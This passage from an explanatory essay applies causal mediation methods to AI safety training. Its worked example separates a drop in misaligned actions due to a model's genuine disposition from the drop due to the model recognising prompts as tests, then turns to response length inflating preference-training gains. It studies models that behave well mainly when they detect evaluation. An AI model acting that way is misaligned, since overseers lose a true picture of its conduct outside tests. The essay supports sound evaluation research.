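All of this assumes that the arrow runs from Z to M. If it runs from M to Z, the disposition M can affect behaviour through two paths, M → Y and M → Z → Y. The effect through M that avoids Z includes the first path but not the second, so M is the recanting witness and the effect is not identified. The whole effect through M, which includes both paths, is now identified, and an analyst can compute it without measuring Z.

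The AZT example from the first section has this structure. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, so an effect that leaves out only the arrow from antibiotics to survival includes one of these paths and excludes the other. Avin and colleagues show that experiments cannot determine this effect. Leaving out the arrow from painkillers to survival does not cause this problem, because in their graph headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

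The developers can't assume they know whether recognition influences the disposition or the reverse. In a model's written reasoning, the harm in a request may come up first, and only then the question of whether such an obvious temptation is a test. The two may also influence each other within one answer, in which case the developers have to fix when they measure each variable. Suppose they measure recognition before the disposition, as Z₁, and again after it, as Z₂, so that the graph contains Z₁ → M → Z₂. The effect that runs through M and avoids Z₁ is identified, but it includes the effect of any later recognition that the disposition causes. The effect that runs through M and avoids both Z₁ and Z₂ is not identified.

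### The identification formula

With Z upstream of M, let W stand for features of the prompt that training cannot change, such as how blatant the harm is. Wu and colleagues give the formula for the developers' nested counterfactual, which they take from earlier work by Miles and colleagues. For discrete variables it is

E[Y(0, Z(0), M(1, Z(0)))] = Σ E[Y | A=0, z, m, w] P(m | A=1, z, w) P(z | A=0, w) P(w),

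where the sum runs over all values of w, z and m. The calculation takes test recognition as often as it occurs in the old model, adds the disposition that the new model shows at each level of recognition, and reads off how the old model behaves at that combination. The effect is this average minus E[Y(0)].

The derivation has four steps.

1. Split the average by the values of W, Z(0) and M(1, z). This needs only the rules of probability and gives Σ E[Y(0, z, m) | Z(0)=z, M(1, z)=m, w] P(M(1, z)=m | Z(0)=z, w) P(Z(0)=z | w) P(w).
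2. Assume cross-world independence: among prompts with the same w, M(1, z) is independent of the pair Y(0, z, m) and Z(0). The condition M(1, z)=m then drops out of the first factor, and Z(0)=z drops out of the second.
3. Assume no unmeasured confounding. Each factor can then take as conditions the values that actually occurred: A=0, Z=z and M=m for the behaviour, A=1 and Z=z for the disposition, and A=0 for recognition.
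4. Assume consistency, meaning that the potential outcome for the setting that occurred is the value observed. This turns all three factors into quantities that the developers can estimate.

The formula also needs positivity, which means that the combinations it conditions on occur in the data.

The same steps do not identify the whole effect through M. Steen and Vansteelandt show that its expression contains the joint probability of Z(0) and Z(1), and that no later step removes this term.

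### A worked example

This example applies the formula to a new set of invented numbers. All three variables are now binary, there is no direct arrow from A to Y, and no prompt feature needs to be adjusted for. The old model recognises 20% of the prompts as tests, and the new one recognises 80%.

| | Disposition operates, old model | Disposition operates, new model | Misaligned rate without the disposition | Misaligned rate with the disposition |
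|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt not recognised as a test | 30% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Prompt recognised as a test | 50% | 70% | 10% | 5% |

The old model takes the misaligned action on 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34% of the prompts it does not recognise and on 7.5% of those it does. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, its overall rate is 28.7%. The new model's rates are 30% and 6.5%, and with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, its overall rate is 11.2%. The total effect is a drop of 17.5 percentage points.

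For the route A → M → Y, the formula combines the new model's disposition with the old model's recognition, which gives 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 6.5% = 25.3%. The route accounts for 28.7 − 25.3 = 3.4 points, about a fifth of the drop. The other 14.1 points come through test recognition.

The effect through this route can also be calculated starting from the new model. If test recognition stayed at its new level but the model had its old disposition, the misaligned rate would be 0.2 × 34% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 12.8%, so the route accounts for only 1.6 points. Training makes the disposition operate on an extra 20% of prompts whether or not the model recognises a test. This lowers the misaligned rate by 4 points when the model does not recognise a test and by 1 point when it does, and the new model recognises far more tests. This answer and the one that starts from the old model are both correct, but a developer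 who reports 1.6 points should add that the figure is small partly because test recognition had already prevented most of the misaligned actions.

A mediation analysis that leaves out Z gives an estimate of about 6.4 points, nearly twice the actual effect through the intended route. In the old model's data, the misaligned rate is 35.5% where the disposition does not operate and 15.6% where it does, a gap of 19.9 points. Training raises the share of prompts on which the disposition operates from 34% to 66%, so the estimate is 0.32 × 19.9, or about 6.4 points.

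The figure is not a sound estimate of the whole effect through M either, though it happens to come close. That effect depends on how much the tests recognised by the old model overlap with those recognised by the new one. If the new model recognises every test that the old one did, the effect is 5.8 points. If the 20% that the old model recognised are exactly the ones that the new model misses, it is 6.4. The two cases can't be distinguished when each prompt goes through only one model, because they produce the same data. The split of Z's 14.1 points is uncertain by the same 0.6 points. Between 11.1 and 11.7 of them run through A → Z → Y, and the remaining 3.0 to 2.4 run through A → Z → M → Y.

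The range is narrow because it is the product of three modest quantities: how much recognition changes the disposition's effect on behaviour (15 points), how much recognition raises the disposition (0.2), and how far the overlap can vary (0.2). Le and colleagues show that, for a model of this form, the problem disappears when Z and M do not interact in their effect on the outcome. If they interact strongly, the range could be wide enough to matter.

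The criterion applies to experiments that use one setting of A at a time, but developers who keep both checkpoints can run every prompt through both models. If they can measure recognition, they can count how many tests both models recognise. This count gives them the missing joint probability, so they can compute the whole effect through M if the formula's other assumptions hold.

### Objections to the assumptions

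Consistency requires each setting of A and M to mean one thing. A swap between two fixed models meets this requirement for A. It is harder to meet for M, because two prompts may produce the same disposition score for different internal reasons, which affect behaviour differently. In that case, "the behaviour when M is 0.7" has no single value.

The notation also requires that one unit's exposure not affect another unit's outcome. In *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014) study cases where it does, such as when one person's vaccination protects a neighbour. Prompts in separate conversations don't have this problem, but agents that share a workspace do, since one agent's action can change what the next one finds there. The analyst then has to define potential outcomes for the whole group, and the effective sample size is the number of groups.

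Positivity is at risk when the side effect is large. In the worked example, the formula gives a weight of 0.8 to the new model's disposition on unrecognised prompts, which are only 20% of its prompts. If the new model recognised 99% of the tests, that weight would apply to a disposition estimated from only 10 prompts out of 1,000.

Positivity is also in tension with the next assumption. The prompt and the weights determine a language model's internal state as it reads the prompt, apart from small numerical differences. If W described each prompt completely, adjusting for it would cover every confounder among the prompt's features, but Z and M would not vary for a given w and A, so there would be nothing to compare. A coarser W restores the variation but leaves some features out. The developers need a description that captures every feature affecting both variables in a pair and still leaves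 differences between prompts that are as good as random.

The requirement of no unmeasured confounding covers five of the six pairs of variables:

- A with Z, A with M, and A with Y. Nothing confounds these pairs when A is the whole swap, but when A is a single ingredient, the others may confound all three.
- Z with M. An artificial scenario may be easier to recognise as a test and may also state the harm more plainly, which strengthens the disposition.
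- M with Y. A prompt that presses hard towards a goal may weaken the disposition and also make the misaligned action likelier by other means.

A hidden common cause of Z and Y does not prevent the effect from being identified, as Wu and colleagues point out. A generalisation of the recanting witness criterion explains why. In Shpitser's version, which Steen and Vansteelandt describe, variables linked by hidden common causes form a group, and the effect cannot be identified if any group needs both settings of A. On the developers' route, Z and Y both take the old setting, so they can share a hidden cause. M takes the new setting, so the effect cannot be identified if M shares a hidden cause with Z, or with Y when A has a direct arrow to Y.

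The worked example has no direct arrow, and calculating the 25.3% required no data on M. The calculation used the new model's misaligned rates at each level of recognition, reweighted to the old model's level of recognition. Developers who can measure recognition but not the disposition can always make this calculation. When there is a direct arrow, the result combines the intended route with A → Y, and the calculation is no longer valid if Z and Y share a hidden cause, because Z and Y now take different settings of A.

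Cross-world independence is the hardest assumption to defend, because it relates M under the new training to Z and Y under the old, and no ordinary experiment shows their joint distribution. It is usually justified by writing each variable as an unknown function of its causes plus a noise term and assuming that the noise terms are independent. For a language model, the noise consists largely of prompt features missing from W and internal variables missing from the graph.

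Lai, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Reframing cross-world independence for identifying path-specific effects*, trace violations of cross-world independence to omitted mediators. Suppose the safety round also improves the model's ability to foresee harm, which strengthens the disposition and also affects behaviour in other ways. On a given prompt, the new model's disposition depends on its own level of foresight, and the old model's behaviour depends on the old level. A prompt with obvious consequences raises both levels, so the new disposition and the old behaviour are related. Adjusting for one model's foresight does not remove this relation, because the other model's level differs.

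They propose adding the omitted variable to the graph as another mediator, much as researchers deal with confounding by measuring enough confounders. This gives developers something practical to do, but each added mediator brings its own requirements for confounding and positivity. Adding foresight also narrows the effect to paths that avoid both foresight and test recognition, and this narrower effect is not identified if foresight lies downstream of the disposition. It is also unclear when the list of mediators is complete if training changed many of the network's internal features at once.

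Lai and colleagues also distinguish a weaker and a stronger form of the assumption. With two mediators, the weaker form is enough to identify three effects: A → Y, A → M → Y, and the combined effect of the two routes through Z. Separating all four routes also requires Z(0) and Z(1) to be independent. In the worked example, the effect through A → Z → M → Y would be 2.5 points if they were independent. Developers with both checkpoints can test this condition if they can measure recognition. It will probably fail, because features that reveal a test to one model are likely to reveal it to its successor.

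Another approach avoids cross-world quantities by splitting the exposure into parts that someone could apply separately. According to *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), its results are closely related to those from nested counterfactuals, except where there is a recanting witness.

### Proxies for hidden variables

The formula requires measurements of Z, but developers may have only imperfect signs that a model recognises a test. Suppose the developers in the worked example have a detector, R, that flags 90% of the prompts the model recognises as tests and 10% of the others. If they use R in place of Z, the route A → M → Y appears to carry 4.7 points instead of 3.4, because adjusting for an imperfect measurement removes only part of the confounding.

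With known error rates, the developers could correct for this. They would look for two numbers, h(0) for unflagged prompts and h(1) for flagged ones, that average out to the right misaligned rate at each true level of recognition:

0.9 h(0) + 0.1 h(1) = 30% and 0.1 h(0) + 0.9 h(1) = 6.5%.

The solution is h(0) = 32.9% and h(1) = 3.6%. The detector flags 26% of the old model's prompts, so the average of h is 0.74 × 32.9% + 0.26 × 3.6% = 25.3%, the correct answer. A function like h that gives the right average using only the proxy is called a bridge function.

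The developers wouldn't know the error rates or the two target rates, because true recognition is hidden. Proximal causal inference, the approach behind both 2026 papers, uses a second proxy to make up for this. Wu and colleagues apply it to a hidden Z. With Q as the second proxy, and W left out for brevity, their main method solves two equations in turn:

E[Y | Q, M, A=0] = E[h₀(R, M) | Q, M, A=0],

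E[h₀(R, M) | Q, A=1] = E[h₁(R) | Q, A=1].

The target is then the average of h₁(R) in the old model. The equation for h₀ uses the old model's data to link behaviour to the proxy R at each level of the disposition. The equation for h₁ averages over the disposition as it occurs in the new model. Each value of Q gives a separate equation, so a Q with two values is enough to solve for the two unknown values of h₁.

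This works only if the proxies meet strict conditions. Given true recognition, the training setting and W, Q must carry no further information about the disposition or the behaviour, though training may affect Q directly. Given true recognition and W, R must be independent of training, Q and the disposition, though it may affect behaviour. The method also needs completeness, roughly meaning that every variation in the hidden variable shows up in the proxy. For discrete variables, each proxy must have at least as many categories as the hidden variable. The bridge functions must exist, and all the earlier assumptions, including cross-world independence, must still hold.

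Wu and colleagues tested a version that combines several such methods on simulated data that met these conditions. With 1,000 observations, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 93.0% of 300 repetitions in one set-up and 91.7% in another. When analyses treated the proxies as Z itself, their intervals contained the true value only 21% to 34% of the time.

Their real example asks how a college-preparatory track in American high schools affects adult wages through cognitive ability, excluding effects through hidden traits such as self-discipline. One set of proxies for these traits is lateness, absence and homework time, and the other is suspensions, fights and arrests. The effect through cognitive ability lowers wages by $3.47 an hour when the hidden traits are held at their general-track level, but raises them by $3.18 when the traits are held at their college-track level.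 Both intervals exclude zero. The choice of level halved the answer in the worked example, and here it reverses the sign. Wu and colleagues suggest that higher ability without matching self-discipline leads to a poor fit at work. A failed proxy condition could also produce a surprising sign. The analysis requires the school track to affect suspensions and fights only through the hidden traits, but a track also changes a student's classmates.

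Suitable proxies for test recognition would be hard to find. A model's written remark that a prompt looks like a test could serve as Q, provided that writing it does not change what the model does next. R is harder to find, because the safety round must not affect it except through recognition. That rules out most readings of the model's internals, which training can shift directly. An outside rating of how artificial a prompt looks also fails. The old model recognises fewer tests, so the ones it does recognise tend to look more artificial, and the rating therefore depends on the training setting even when recognition is the same. The developers may also be unable to measure the disposition directly, and Wu and colleagues leave to future work the case in which the mediator is hidden too.

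Bai and colleagues instead consider the case where Z is measured but a hidden variable may affect the exposure A as well as Z, M and Y. They again use two proxies, this time for the hidden confounder. The first may be related to A but must be independent of the other proxy and of Z, M and Y given A, the confounder and the measured covariates. The second may affect Y but must be independent of A, Z and M given the confounder and those covariates. Consistency, positivity, no further confounding and cross-world independence must all hold after accounting for the hidden confounder, and completeness again requires each proxy to have at least as many categories as the hidden variable.

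Four methods can compute the effect, each using a different set of three bridge functions. An estimator that combines them remains valid if any one set is correctly modelled. In simulations of 1,000 observations, its intervals contained the true effect about 95% to 97% of the time in all five scenarios, whereas the intervals from one of the single methods did so only 6% of the time when its own model was wrong. Combining the methods protects against errors in the statistical models but not against poor proxies.

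Their application shows how much the method depends on the choice of proxies. Earlier studies had found that good prenatal care seems to raise the risk of preterm birth through preeclampsia, a disorder of high blood pressure in pregnancy. This is possibly because care prompts women to stop smoking, and withdrawal may worsen preeclampsia. Bai and colleagues therefore use 174,042 American birth records to study the effect that runs through preeclampsia but not through smoking. They use marital status and high blood pressure before pregnancy as proxies for hidden social and biological factors. The method requires that high blood pressure before pregnancy have no direct effect on preeclampsia or prenatal care. This is a strong assumption, since doctors regard it as a risk factor for preeclampsia and a reason for closer care.

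The developers may have better proxies for this second problem than for hidden recognition. Suppose the confounder is how blatant the harm in a prompt is, which they cannot measure exactly. Two people could rate every prompt independently, and the tested models would never see the ratings, so neither rating could affect recognition, disposition or behaviour. A five-point scale would be enough only if blatancy has no more than five levels that matter. The raters' errors would also have to be unrelated, which is doubtful if both raters are language models trained on similar data, because they may overlook the same harms.

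## Substitutes for an effect that cannot be identified

When test recognition comes before the disposition, developers who run each prompt through only one model cannot identify the effect along A → Z → M → Y or the whole effect through M, which includes that route. They have good reason to want both, since a large effect along A → Z → M → Y is a warning about behaviour outside tests. If the disposition comes first, they cannot identify the effect along the intended route either. Researchers have dealt with such cases by merging the two variables, defining a different quantity, making further assumptions, or accepting a range instead of a single number.

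### Treating recognition and disposition as one mediator

The simplest substitute combines Z and M into a single mediator with two components. The effect through the pair is E[Y(0, Z(1), M(1)) − Y(0)], the change in the old model's behaviour if both variables took their new values. The rest of the total effect runs through the direct arrow A → Y. With the invented numbers from the first section, 11 of the 12 points run through the pair and 1 through the direct arrow.

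This effect avoids the recanting witness because Z takes its new value on every route. The developers also needn't know whether recognition influences the disposition or the reverse, and a hidden common cause of Z and M does not prevent identification. They must still assume cross-world independence between the pair and the behaviour, and adjust for anything that confounds the pair with the behaviour.

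However, the joint effect does not separate the intended channel from the side effect. In the worked example, all 17.5 points run through the pair, but this would also be true if training had improved only test recognition. The joint effect is more useful as a check on the graph, because a large remainder along A → Y means that training changed the behaviour through something the developers have not measured.

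### Drawing the disposition at random

VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins proposed a different quantity in 2014, now usually called an interventional effect. A natural indirect effect gives each prompt the disposition that this same prompt would have had under the new training. An interventional effect gives it a disposition drawn at random from those that the new training produces across all prompts with the same features W. If G(a) is a random draw from the distribution of M(a) given W, the interventional indirect effect for the old model is

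E[Y(0, G(1)) − Y(0, G(0))].

Both terms come from one formula, which *Types of path-specific causal mediation effects* sets out step by step:

E[Y(a, G(a′))] = Σ E[Y | A=a, z, m, w] P(z | A=a, w) P(m | A=a′, w) P(w).

The joint distribution of Z(0) and Z(1) doesn't appear in it. In the worked example the calculation takes three steps.

1. The disposition operates on 34% of prompts in the old model and on 66% in the new one, a rise of 32 percentage points.
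2. In the old model, the disposition lowers the misaligned rate by 20 points on the 80% of prompts it does not recognise as tests and by 5 points on the other 20%. The average is 17 points.
3. The interventional effect is 0.32 × 17, a drop of 5.4 points.

The effect is identified even with an exposure-induced confounder, and identification doesn't require cross-world independence. It does require positivity, no unmeasured confounding of A with M or Y, and no unmeasured confounding of M with Y after adjustment for A, Z and W.

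But 5.4 is not an estimate of the natural indirect effect, which lies between 5.8 and 6.4 points however much the tests that the two models recognise overlap. The two effects differ because the random draw breaks the link between recognition and disposition within each prompt. Even a draw from the old model's own distribution lowers that model's misaligned rate from 28.7% to 28.2%. The interventional direct and indirect effects therefore add up to E[Y(1, G(1)) − Y(0, G(0))], which generally differs from the total effect. Here both totals happen to be 17.5 points, because recognition rates of 20% and 80% have the same variance and the draw shifts both models' misaligned rates equally.

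An analyst can keep the link between recognition and disposition by drawing the disposition from prompts with the same level of recognition. According to the course notes, the effect then covers only A → M → Y, and in the worked example it equals 3.4 points. This is a sound answer for that route, but the effects along the unidentified routes still cannot be identified.

### An indirect effect that no prompt experiences

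A more serious consequence of the random draw is that interventional effects can be nonzero even when no unit's outcome responds to the change in its own mediator, meaning that Yᵢ(a, M(1)) = Yᵢ(a, M(0)) for every unit i and both settings a. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proposed criteria that any measure of mediation should meet. The most basic, the sharp null criterion, is that the measure should be zero in this case. Natural indirect effects meet it by definition.

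Suppose half of the prompts are obvious tests, and both models avoid the misaligned action whenever they recognise a test. The new training switches the disposition from off to on for these prompts, but this doesn't change the behaviour. Neither model recognises the other half as tests, so the disposition alone decides the behaviour there, and it operates on the same 50% of these prompts before and after training. Training has therefore not prevented a misaligned action through the disposition on any prompt. But the share of all prompts with an operating disposition has risen by 50 points, from 25% to 75%, and an operating disposition would prevent the action on half of all prompts. The interventional effect is the product of the two, 0.5 × 0.5, which is a drop of 25 points in the rate of misaligned action.

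If recognition never changed, the developers could adjust for it as a fixed feature of the prompt, and the 25 points would disappear. They can't do this if training changes recognition on some further prompts. In Miles's counterexample, which has the same structure and a binary outcome, the interventional effect can come arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4 even though no unit has any effect through the mediator.

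VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated this objection in 2017. They replied that the problem would arise only in extremely unusual circumstances, because the units whose mediator responds to the exposure would have to be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles answers that an analyst who wants to rule this out has to assume that it does not happen. Even with that assumption, the interventional effect can have the wrong sign when every individual effect points in the same direction. The 2017 reply is also less reassuring for safety training than for most medical treatments, because developers train on cases where harm is easy to label, and a model may already behave well on many of these for other reasons.

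Miles proves that interventional effects can fail the sharp null criterion even without an exposure-induced confounder, if cross-world independence doesn't hold. Interventional effects were meant to avoid relying on that assumption. Most of the extra conditions that restore the criterion also identify the natural effect, and in those cases the substitute has little advantage.

Interventional effects still describe the result of an action, but not a mechanism. For example, Miles asks whether adherence to treatment explains why, among HIV patients in Nigeria, one drug regimen fails to suppress the virus more often than another. The estimated interventional effect through adherence is 0.14 percentage points and not statistically significant. Even an exactly correct estimate would show only how much more often treatment would fail, with every patient on the first regimen, if someone assigned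 adherence levels at random from that regimen's distribution instead of the second's. It would not show that adherence mediated the effect in any patient.

Miles finds the same defect in an older measure, the portion eliminated, which is the total effect minus the controlled direct effect at some fixed m. It can be non-zero even when training never changes the disposition, because it includes interaction as well as mediation. In the worked example, training would lower the misaligned rate by 9 points if the disposition operated on every prompt and by 18 points if it operated on none. Subtracting these from the total effect of 17.5 points gives a portion eliminated of 8.5 points in the first case and −0.5 in the second. Both numbers correctly predict how much smaller training's effect would be if the disposition were fixed, but neither measures how much of the improvement came through the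 disposition.

### Recanting twins

Díaz (2022), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, looks for an identified quantity that still works as a test of mechanism. The approach changes the information that an arrow carries without changing the variable at its tail. Díaz compares this to audit studies, in which researchers send employers applications that differ in a detail such as the applicant's name. The researchers change what the employer learns about an applicant's race, rather than the race itself.

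Vo and colleagues developed the method for the four routes in the developers' graph. The natural effects along A → Z → Y and A → Z → M → Y both require a prompt's old recognition on one arrow and its new recognition on the other. The method replaces one of the two values with a stand-in. Let T(a) be a random draw from the distribution of Z(a) given W. T(0) is called the recanting twin of Z(1), and T(1) the twin of Z(0). The twin effects are

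A → Z → Y: E[Y(0, Z(1), M(1, T(1))) − Y(0, Z(0), M(1, T(1)))],

A → Z → M → Y: E[Y(0, T(0), M(1, Z(1))) − Y(0, T(0), M(1, Z(0)))].

For A → Y and A → M → Y, which need no stand-in, the method keeps the natural effects.

For the effect along A → Z → M → Y, the disposition responds to the prompt's own change in recognition, and only the recognition that acts directly on behaviour is random. The calculation again has three steps.

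1. With the old level of recognition, the new model's disposition would operate on 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54% of prompts. With the new level it operates on 66%, so recognition adds 12 percentage points.
2. At the old level of recognition, an operating disposition lowers the misaligned rate by 17 points on average, as before.
3. The twin effect is 0.12 × 17, a drop of 2.0 points.

This construction lets twins meet a version of the sharp null criterion, which Díaz adapts to single routes. A prompt contributes nothing if training leaves its recognition unchanged, if the change in recognition leaves its disposition unchanged, or if its disposition has no influence on behaviour at any level of recognition. In each case, the two terms of the contrast are identical. With interventional effects, however, a change in one prompt's disposition can count towards another prompt's behaviour. In the example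 with two halves, the effect along A → M → Y is zero, as it should be, because each prompt keeps its own recognition.

Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, proposed a related construction in which they run a second copy of the causal model with fresh background noise and send the changed value of A only along the chosen path. The recognition that reaches M in the second copy is then unrelated to the recognition that reaches Y directly, so the effect is identified even if there is a recanting witness.

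Identifying twin effects still requires independent noise terms for Z, M and Y, so it relies on the cross-world assumptions that interventional effects drop. The four twin effects also may not add up to the total effect, so the decomposition needs a fifth term for the difference. Suppose the new model in the worked example recognised 50% of prompts as tests instead of 80%. The twin effects would be 3.4 points for A → M → Y, 1.0 for A → Z → M → Y and 6.3 for A → Z → Y, or 10.7 altogether. The total drop would be only 10.45 points, so the fifth term would be about −0.3, which can't be attributed to any path.

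With the original 80%, the effects are 3.4, 2.0 and 12.1 points. They add up to 17.5, and the fifth term is exactly zero. The twin effects still differ from the natural effects. The natural effect along A → Z → M → Y is between 2.4 and 3.0 points, not 2.0, and the one along A → Z → Y is between 11.1 and 11.7 points, not 12.1. The fifth term equals the natural effect through both Z routes together minus the sum of the two twin effects, so an error on one route can cancel an error on the other. Although the term is always zero when Z is not an exposure-induced confounder, a zero does not show that the twin effects equal the natural effects.

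### When twins mislead about sign and rank

Twin effects have the right sign if the effect along a route has the same sign for every unit. Le and colleagues studied what happens without that guarantee by simulating models in which Z, M and Y were each continuous or binary. In each scenario they tried 320 combinations of four parameters: the effect of A on Z, the effect of Z on M, the interaction of Z and M, and the correlation between Z(0) and Z(1). They computed both kinds of effect from ten million simulated units per combination, so sampling error was negligible.

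Depending on the scenario, twin and natural effects had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of settings and ranked the four routes differently in 15% to 56%. The detailed results include one higher figure for ranking differences, 59.7%, when Z was binary and M and Y were continuous. When Z and Y were binary and M was continuous, effects of opposite sign typically differed by less than 5 percentage points.

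The correlation between Z(0) and Z(1), which cannot be learned from ordinary data, had the clearest effect on the errors. Ranking errors became more frequent as this correlation grew more negative, and sign errors became less frequent as it grew more positive. Particular combinations of the other parameters also affected the errors, but without a consistent pattern. The size of the fifth term did not predict either kind of error, as expected if errors on the two Z routes can cancel.

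The percentages don't estimate how often real analyses go wrong, because Le and colleagues chose the parameter values without any particular application in mind and built in strong interactions. In the scenarios with a binary Z, the formula printed for the twin omits a transformation used for Z itself and yields probabilities above 1 and below 0. This is presumably a misprint, but if the simulation code contained the same error, the results for those scenarios would be wrong.

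Two successive models probably recognise many of the same tests, so the developers' case is among the more favourable ones in the simulations. Even so, a twin effect is better evidence that a route exists than of how much of the effect runs through it.

### Assumptions that settle the missing overlap

An analyst can also keep the natural effect and make assumptions strong enough to identify it. Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele showed in 2014 that monotonicity is sufficient when the exposure-induced confounder is binary. Monotonicity means that if the exposure changes the confounder, it always does so in the same direction. For the developers, this means that the new model must recognise as a test every prompt that the old model recognises as one.

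The recognition rates then determine how much the prompts recognised by the two models overlap. Both models recognise 20% of the prompts, only the new model recognises 60%, and neither recognises the remaining 20%. Giving the old model the new disposition produces misaligned rates of 6.5%, 26% and 30% in these groups. The average is 0.2 × 6.5% + 0.6 × 26% + 0.2 × 30% = 22.9%, compared with 28.7% in the old model, so the whole effect through M is 5.8 percentage points.

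The assumption is easy to defend in some medical trials. If A is assignment to a drug and Z is taking it, few patients would take the drug only when told not to. The assumption is harder to defend for test recognition, because further training may teach a model new signs of a test and make it lose old ones, particularly if the developers also changed the format of their tests. Developers with both checkpoints can look for prompts that only the old model recognised as tests, but if they can measure recognition that well, they don't need the assumption.

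Lai and colleagues discuss a stronger assumption, that Z(0) and Z(1) are independent, which would also determine the overlap. Under this assumption, the whole effect through M in the worked example is 5.9 points. This is close to the result under monotonicity, but the two assumptions contradict each other, because independence implies that the new model misses a fifth of the tests that the old one recognised.

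Other assumptions make the overlap irrelevant. One, noted in the previous section, is that Z and M do not interact in their effect on the behaviour. Le and colleagues show that, under this assumption, twin and natural effects are equal for a linear outcome model. Miles gives another condition, that A and M do not interact on average in their effect on the behaviour within groups that share the same W and the same value of the mediator under one setting of A. The natural indirect effect, the interventional effect and the portion eliminated are then all equal, even with an exposure-induced confounder.

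These conditions are hard to satisfy when the outcome is a rate that training pushes towards zero. In the worked example, the disposition halves the misaligned rate whether or not the model recognises a test. The disposition and test recognition still interact, because the effects are measured in percentage points, and halving 40% removes 20 points while halving 10% removes only 5. The disposition can prevent fewer misaligned actions when something else already prevents most of them.

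If training raises recognition by the same amount on every prompt with the same W, a linear model can also allow an interaction. Le and colleagues prove that the two kinds of effect are then identified and equal. A binary measure of recognition can't meet this condition unless training changes it on every such prompt or on none. With a continuous recognition score, the developers could compare the two checkpoints to check whether the shift is roughly constant.

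### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Developers who do not want to choose an assumption can report every value that the data allow. In the worked example, let q be the share of prompts that both models recognise as tests, which can be anything from 0 to 0.2. The whole effect through M is then 6.4 − 3q points, and the effect along A → Z → M → Y is 3.0 − 3q points. The coefficient 3 is the 15-point interaction multiplied by 0.2, the amount that recognition adds to the disposition.

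| Method | Whole effect through M | Effect along A → Z → M → Y |
|---|---|---|
| Natural effect, any overlap | 5.8 to 6.4 | 2.4 to 3.0 |
| Natural effect, monotonicity | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| Natural effect, Z(0) and Z(1) independent | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Interventional effect | 5.4 | — |
| Recanting twins | 5.4, adding A → M → Y | 2.0 |

All figures are reductions in percentage points. The twin and interventional figures for M match only because training adds the same 20 points to the disposition at both levels of recognition.

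The formulas with q also serve as a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the answer varies with a quantity the data don't determine. If the developers have reason to think the new model still recognises at least half of the tests the old one did, then q is at least 0.1 and the whole effect through M is between 5.8 and 6.1 points. The value of measuring the overlap depends on the width of the range. A range of 0.6 points would hardly alter a decision, but one that included zero might.

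This range still assumes cross-world independence between the noise terms of M and Y. Miles cites several papers that bound the natural indirect effect without any such assumption. Their bounds can't be narrower than this range, because they allow every relation between the new disposition and the old model's behaviour that is consistent with the data.

Le and colleagues instead bound the gap between a twin effect and its natural counterpart. For a binary outcome, they derive two upper limits for each Z route from observable probabilities and use the smaller. One limit relies only on the fact that the unidentified probability lies between 0 and 1. It is valid but can be extremely loose. In the worked example, it allows a gap of up to 77 points for twin effects of 2.0 and 12.1.

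The other version is often tighter, but its derivation wrongly assumes that if a change in Z alters a unit's outcome at one value of M, it also does so at any other. This is untrue when Z and M interact. Suppose the old model never recognises a test, the new one recognises 10% of prompts as tests, and its disposition operates on exactly those prompts. Suppose also that the outcome occurs only where recognition and disposition are both present. The natural effect along A → Z → Y is then 10 points. The twin effect is only 1 point, because recognition drawn at random is present on only 10% of the prompts where the disposition operates. The gap of 9 points exceeds the published limit of 2. Developers with a binary or coarsely graded Z do better to use the overlap to bound the natural effect directly.

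Le and colleagues also give a lower limit for the two gaps together, which is the absolute value of the fifth term. A large fifth term therefore means that at least one twin effect is misleading. In the worked example the limit is zero, even though both twin effects are inaccurate.

### Which substitute fits which safety question

If the developers want to know whether the safety round changed behaviour through anything besides the disposition and test recognition, the joint mediator is the right choice. They don't have to decide which of the two comes first. A remainder near zero would suggest that nothing else had much effect, although opposite effects through two unmeasured channels could also cancel out and give the same result.

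A twin effect can show whether test recognition activates the disposition at all. If the assumptions about noise and confounding hold, a clearly non-zero value for A → Z → M → Y means that some of the improvement depends on test recognition. A value near zero is weaker evidence, since opposite effects on different prompts can cancel. Twins were least reliable for rankings in the simulations, so the twin value should not be used to decide whether this route matters more than the intended one.

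The natural effect with a measured overlap is the best choice for estimating the size of the whole effect through the disposition, and bounds on the natural effect are the next best. An interventional effect would suit a developer who plans to give the old model the new model's range of dispositions without matching them to prompts. It should not be used to support the claim that the safety round worked by strengthening the disposition, because it can be large even if the round did not strengthen the disposition on any prompt.

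The effect along the intended route, A → M → Y, needs a substitute only if the disposition affects recognition. M is then the recanting witness, and the developers can give it a twin in the same way. The missing quantity is now the joint distribution of M(0) and M(1), so they would have to measure the disposition on the same prompts in both models. This is harder than counting the tests that both models recognise.

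## Response length as a side effect removed by regression

Preference training teaches a model to write the kind of answer people choose when comparing two. It also tends to make answers longer, and both human and language-model judges tend to favour longer answers. When a trained model wins more comparisons, part of the gain may therefore come from length alone. Length is among the easiest side-effect channels to study because it can be measured by counting words. Here A is the preference training, Y is whether the judge prefers the answer, Z is the answer's length and M is its useful content.

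### Length in early preference training

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama models with seven billion parameters to maximise the score from a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer. They used three datasets: long answers to general questions (WebGPT), answers to technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD).

To separate the effect of length from other effects, they sorted the answers from before and after training by length into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and calculated the rise in reward within each bucket. The average rise, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket, estimates the gain among answers of similar length. The rest of the gain comes from answers moving into longer, higher-scoring buckets.

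They also trained models on a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, then compared the answers with those of the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after standard training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
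| Win rate over the starting model, standard training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
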